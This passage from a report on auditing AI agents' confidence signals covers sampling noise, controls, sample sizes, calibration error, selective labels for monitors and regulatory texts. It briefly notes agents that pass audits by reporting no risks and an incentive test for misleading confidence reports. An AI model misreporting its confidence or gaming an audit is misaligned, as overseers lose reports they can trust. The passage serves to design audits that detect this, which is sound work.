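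The second audit mistook sampling noise for real differences. The gap that Prasad measures between two actions can't be negative, so chance differences between two samples push it above zero even if both come from the same distribution. For samples of size n from a distribution with standard deviation σ, the false gap is typically about

$$c\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where c is a constant. Prasad measured it in a Breakout state with widely varying returns by repeatedly comparing two samples from the same distribution. With 200 returns per sample, the average false gap was about 0.07 and the 95th percentile was about 0.22, larger than most real effects. The second audit had counted any gap above a small fixed threshold as real. It "confirmed" two-thirds of the reported trade-offs, and all of these were noise.

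The noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many returns would reduce it from 0.22 to about 0.07. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 3,900 returns, or 200 × (0.22/0.05)². The final audit used 2,000 returns per action and compared each gap with the noise in the same state instead of with a fixed threshold.

Controls with known answers would have exposed both errors, provided they included cases with a risk and cases without one. A positive control contains a real risk of known size, such as a gamble in RiskyGrid, the corridor game where Prasad set the size of every gamble. The first audit's duplicated generators would have given each gamble a single outcome, so the audit would have refuted risks that were there. A negative control contains no difference to find, such as two samples from the same action. The second audit would have reported a risk even in that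 case.

An audit needs both positive and negative controls. With only positive controls, an audit that confirms everything would pass, and with only negative controls, so would one that refutes everything.

Controls should also be about as hard to detect as the risks in question. Prasad's harder version of RiskyGrid included gambles as small as 0.05, close to the limit of what the audit could detect, and states with no gamble. The audit wrongly confirmed a risk in one of the ten states without a gamble, which is about the false-positive rate its tests allow.

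An auditor could build similar controls for coding agents, although this is a proposal. The auditor would take patches known to work, plant a bug in some, and make a harmless change, such as renaming a variable, in others. A useful signal should fall for the bugs and stay about the same for the harmless changes. The internal signal that Jiang and colleagues studied would probably fail this test, because shorter variable names changed it more clearly than real bugs did.

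### How many cases are enough

Suppose an operator wants to let an agent work without review whenever its confidence is above some threshold, and n independent test cases above that threshold all succeed. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p:

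$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A single failure raises the requirement by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Only cases where the model reports confidence above the threshold count. If one task in five produces such a case, the auditor needs about 1,500 tasks to collect 299 cases.

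The bottom row applies to the earlier example of records worth $50,000, where a review was worthwhile above a 0.01% risk. Collecting 30,000 high-confidence cases with no failures would be hard, which strengthens the case for always having a person review such actions first.

Reports from the same attempt are not independent, because one misunderstanding can affect them all. If an auditor collects m reports from each attempt, with a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, a total of n reports is worth roughly

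$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 reports from each of 15 attempts and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 reports are worth about 29. If all of them succeeded, the auditor could only conclude that the failure rate was below about 10%. The FDA warns that ignoring repeated measurements can make confidence intervals too narrow. Cao avoided this by resampling whole tasks, along with all the attempts at them, when estimating the margin of error.

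### Why a small sample distorts the ECE

Few bins contain exactly the predicted share of successes, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Because the ECE uses absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. In a bin with m cases and a success rate of p, the average gap due to chance is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi m}}$$

If a perfectly calibrated model's reports are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the evaluator sorts them into ten bins, the model's ECE would average about 0.10 on 100 tasks and about 0.01 on 10,000. An ECE of 0.10 on 100 tasks is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration.

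Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose answers reported at 81% confidence are right 89% of the time, and equally many answers reported at 89% are right 81% of the time. Every report is off by eight points, but in a bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the measured gap is zero. More data does not fix this unless the bins also become narrower.

The best number of bins therefore depends on the sample size. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated data with a known calibration error and compared that error with the measured ECE. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived upper bounds on the bias for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of cases, and the number of bins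 that minimises those bounds.

A newer method, *V-ECE* (2026), fits a recalibration function and then uses it to estimate calibration error on separate data. For the usual absolute error, the function only has to identify whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each point. Mistaking one for the other matters more where the model is badly calibrated.

An auditor can also measure the effect of chance on the ECE by simulation. The auditor keeps the model's reports, draws each outcome at random with the probability the model reported, computes the ECE, and repeats this many times. The real ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it exceeds nearly all of the simulated ones.

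### Testing many things at once

An audit that tests many tasks, wordings and subgroups will find some apparent failures by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real failures, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In Prasad's audit, about 5% of states appeared to show a trade-off when tested one at a time, which is what chance would produce if there were none.

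Prasad used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. It sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and looks for the largest k that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where q is the accepted share of false findings. The k smallest p-values then count as findings. With 245 states per game and q = 10%, a lone finding needs a p-value below 0.0004. If there are 50 findings, the limit for the 50th rises to 0.02. After this correction, none of the QR-DQN trade-offs in the MinAtar games remained.

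Choosing the criteria after seeing the results can also create false findings, and no formula corrects for that. Cao set the criteria for a persistent error in advance, including a typical size of at least eight percentage points. Two combinations of agent and predicted outcome met all the criteria. Cao did not count a third, whose typical error was 7.85 points. The FDA likewise recommends fixing the success criteria, the sample size and the method of correcting for multiple tests before the study begins.

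### Repeating the test in less favourable conditions

An audit needs to test a signal under the wordings that users and software will actually produce, because a result from one prompt may not hold under another. Karmakar and Chatterjee also measured how far each model's accuracy varied across four wordings of the same questions. On a sentiment test, the gap between the best and worst wording was 2.8 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 91.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Across ten models, size was a poor predictor of how much the wording mattered, so models of every size need this testing.

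The FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse sites may be appropriate. It also asks for separate results by subgroup, because a good average can hide poor performance in one group. For an AI agent, the equivalents of sites and subgroups would be different organisations' software, tools and types of task. The 1% calculation then applies to each group separately, so an operator who wants the same assurance for five kinds of task needs about 300 successful high-confidence cases of each kind.

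The audit should also include the incentive test from the previous section, which changes the reward for a high report while keeping the tasks the same. The prompt should not give the model permission to mislead. The order of the two versions should vary between tasks, so that practice does not favour one of them.

### When the outcome is missing

A monitor's records lack outcomes for the tasks it stopped, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a court keeps a defendant in jail until trial, it cannot observe whether that person would have committed another crime before trial if released. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision maker sees an outcome only when a score reaches the threshold for acceptance. The same is true of a monitor that uses a confidence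 threshold.

Suppose an agent reports a 90% chance of success on 500 tasks and 30% on another 500. The monitor allows only the first group, and 450 of those tasks succeed. The operator's records don't show how many of the stopped tasks would have succeeded, because they never ran. If 30% would have, the reports are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.81. If 90% would have, the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the monitor has stopped 450 tasks that would have succeeded.

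Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called verification bias, since at least the 1980s. It arises when they evaluate a test only on patients who also received a definitive diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that restricting an evaluation to patients with known outcomes can substantially bias the results.

A common correction gives more weight to cases with known outcomes that resemble the cases without them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such corrections often cannot deal effectively with selective labels, even when no relevant information is hidden. A fixed threshold is an extreme case because no case below it has a known outcome, which leaves nothing there to reweight.

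The most direct solution is to run a random sample of the stopped tasks in a sandbox, where they can do no harm. If an operator runs 50 of 1,000 stopped tasks this way and 45 fail, the estimated failure rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 96%. Random selection matters because a person choosing the tasks would probably pick the safer ones.

Another option is to use several monitors. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the fact that a case blocked by one person might have been allowed by another. If an operator randomly assigned tasks to monitors with thresholds of 40% and 60%, the operator would see outcomes for tasks between those values from the first monitor, but none from either for tasks below 40%. The paper also describes the assumptions needed for an exact estimate as too strong.

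Some tasks cannot be tested safely. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes the outcome. The researchers scored predictions in the usual way when the outcome was certain. For the other patients, they used experts' estimates of what would have happened. An auditor of AI agents could likewise use expert estimates for stopped tasks, but should report those results separately because the experts may be wrong.

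*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that interventions also change the outcomes people do observe. If a monitor hands a task to an expert who completes it, the record shows a success, and an accurate warning looks like a false alarm. The record should therefore include who finished each task. In a simulator, an auditor can replay both options, as Zhang and colleagues did.

When outcomes are slow or expensive to observe, the auditor can check only a limited number of cases and has to choose which ones. A code change may pass its tests today and cause a failure months later. Test results can replace the final outcome only if someone has followed a random sample of changes long enough to measure how often the two differ. For robots, Prasad proposes repeating actions from a controlled starting position, mainly in situations where the model predicts clearly different levels of risk. But with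 fewer repetitions, the noise that spoiled the second audit becomes a larger problem.

### After a model change

An audit applies to the version the auditor tested. The FDA asks developers to record any differences between the tested and released versions of a model and assess how they might affect safety. For a confidence signal, the version should include the prompt as well as the model, since a new prompt nearly tripled the error rate in one test by Salem and colleagues.

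When a model is updated, the auditor should first rerun the old version. Any change in its results comes from the testing software or from chance, not from the new model. Cao confirmed that the software reproduced all 44,901 earlier decisions before testing other thresholds. After this check, the auditor can compare the two versions on the same tasks, and add new tasks in case the developer has trained the new model on the old ones.

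The conditions in which a model is used can change even if the model does not. The FDA recommends a monitoring plan that covers changes in a device's inputs, how common a disease is and how people use the device. A monitor of AI agents could track the types of task, the overall success rate and the share of reports above the threshold. A sudden change in any of these would be a reason to repeat the audit early.

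An audit should also require the signal to be useful, because a model can pass by reporting no risks, as Prasad's recalibrated agents did. Prasad proposes that it should be possible to confirm a model's strongest claims. A monitor's audit could set a similar minimum for the share of failures caught or tasks allowed to run.

### What official texts require

The FDA's draft comes close to describing a test of reported uncertainty, though its recommendations are not binding. It calls information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs important because this information helps reviewers interpret the outputs. For continuous risk scores, it lists calibration plots, decision curves, and receiver operating characteristic curves, which measure discrimination. It also suggests studying whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree. That would show whether a score is stable, but a stable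 score can still be wrong.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how it was measured. The article does not mention confidence or uncertainty outputs, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which could later include calibration. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I.

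The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Concept Paper* sets objectives for the explanations that AI systems give to pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. The explanations should be clear and well timed, and should help the person judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. These objectives do not cover the accuracy of a probability. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, has a section on estimating and validating uncertainty in neural networks. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the AI Act.
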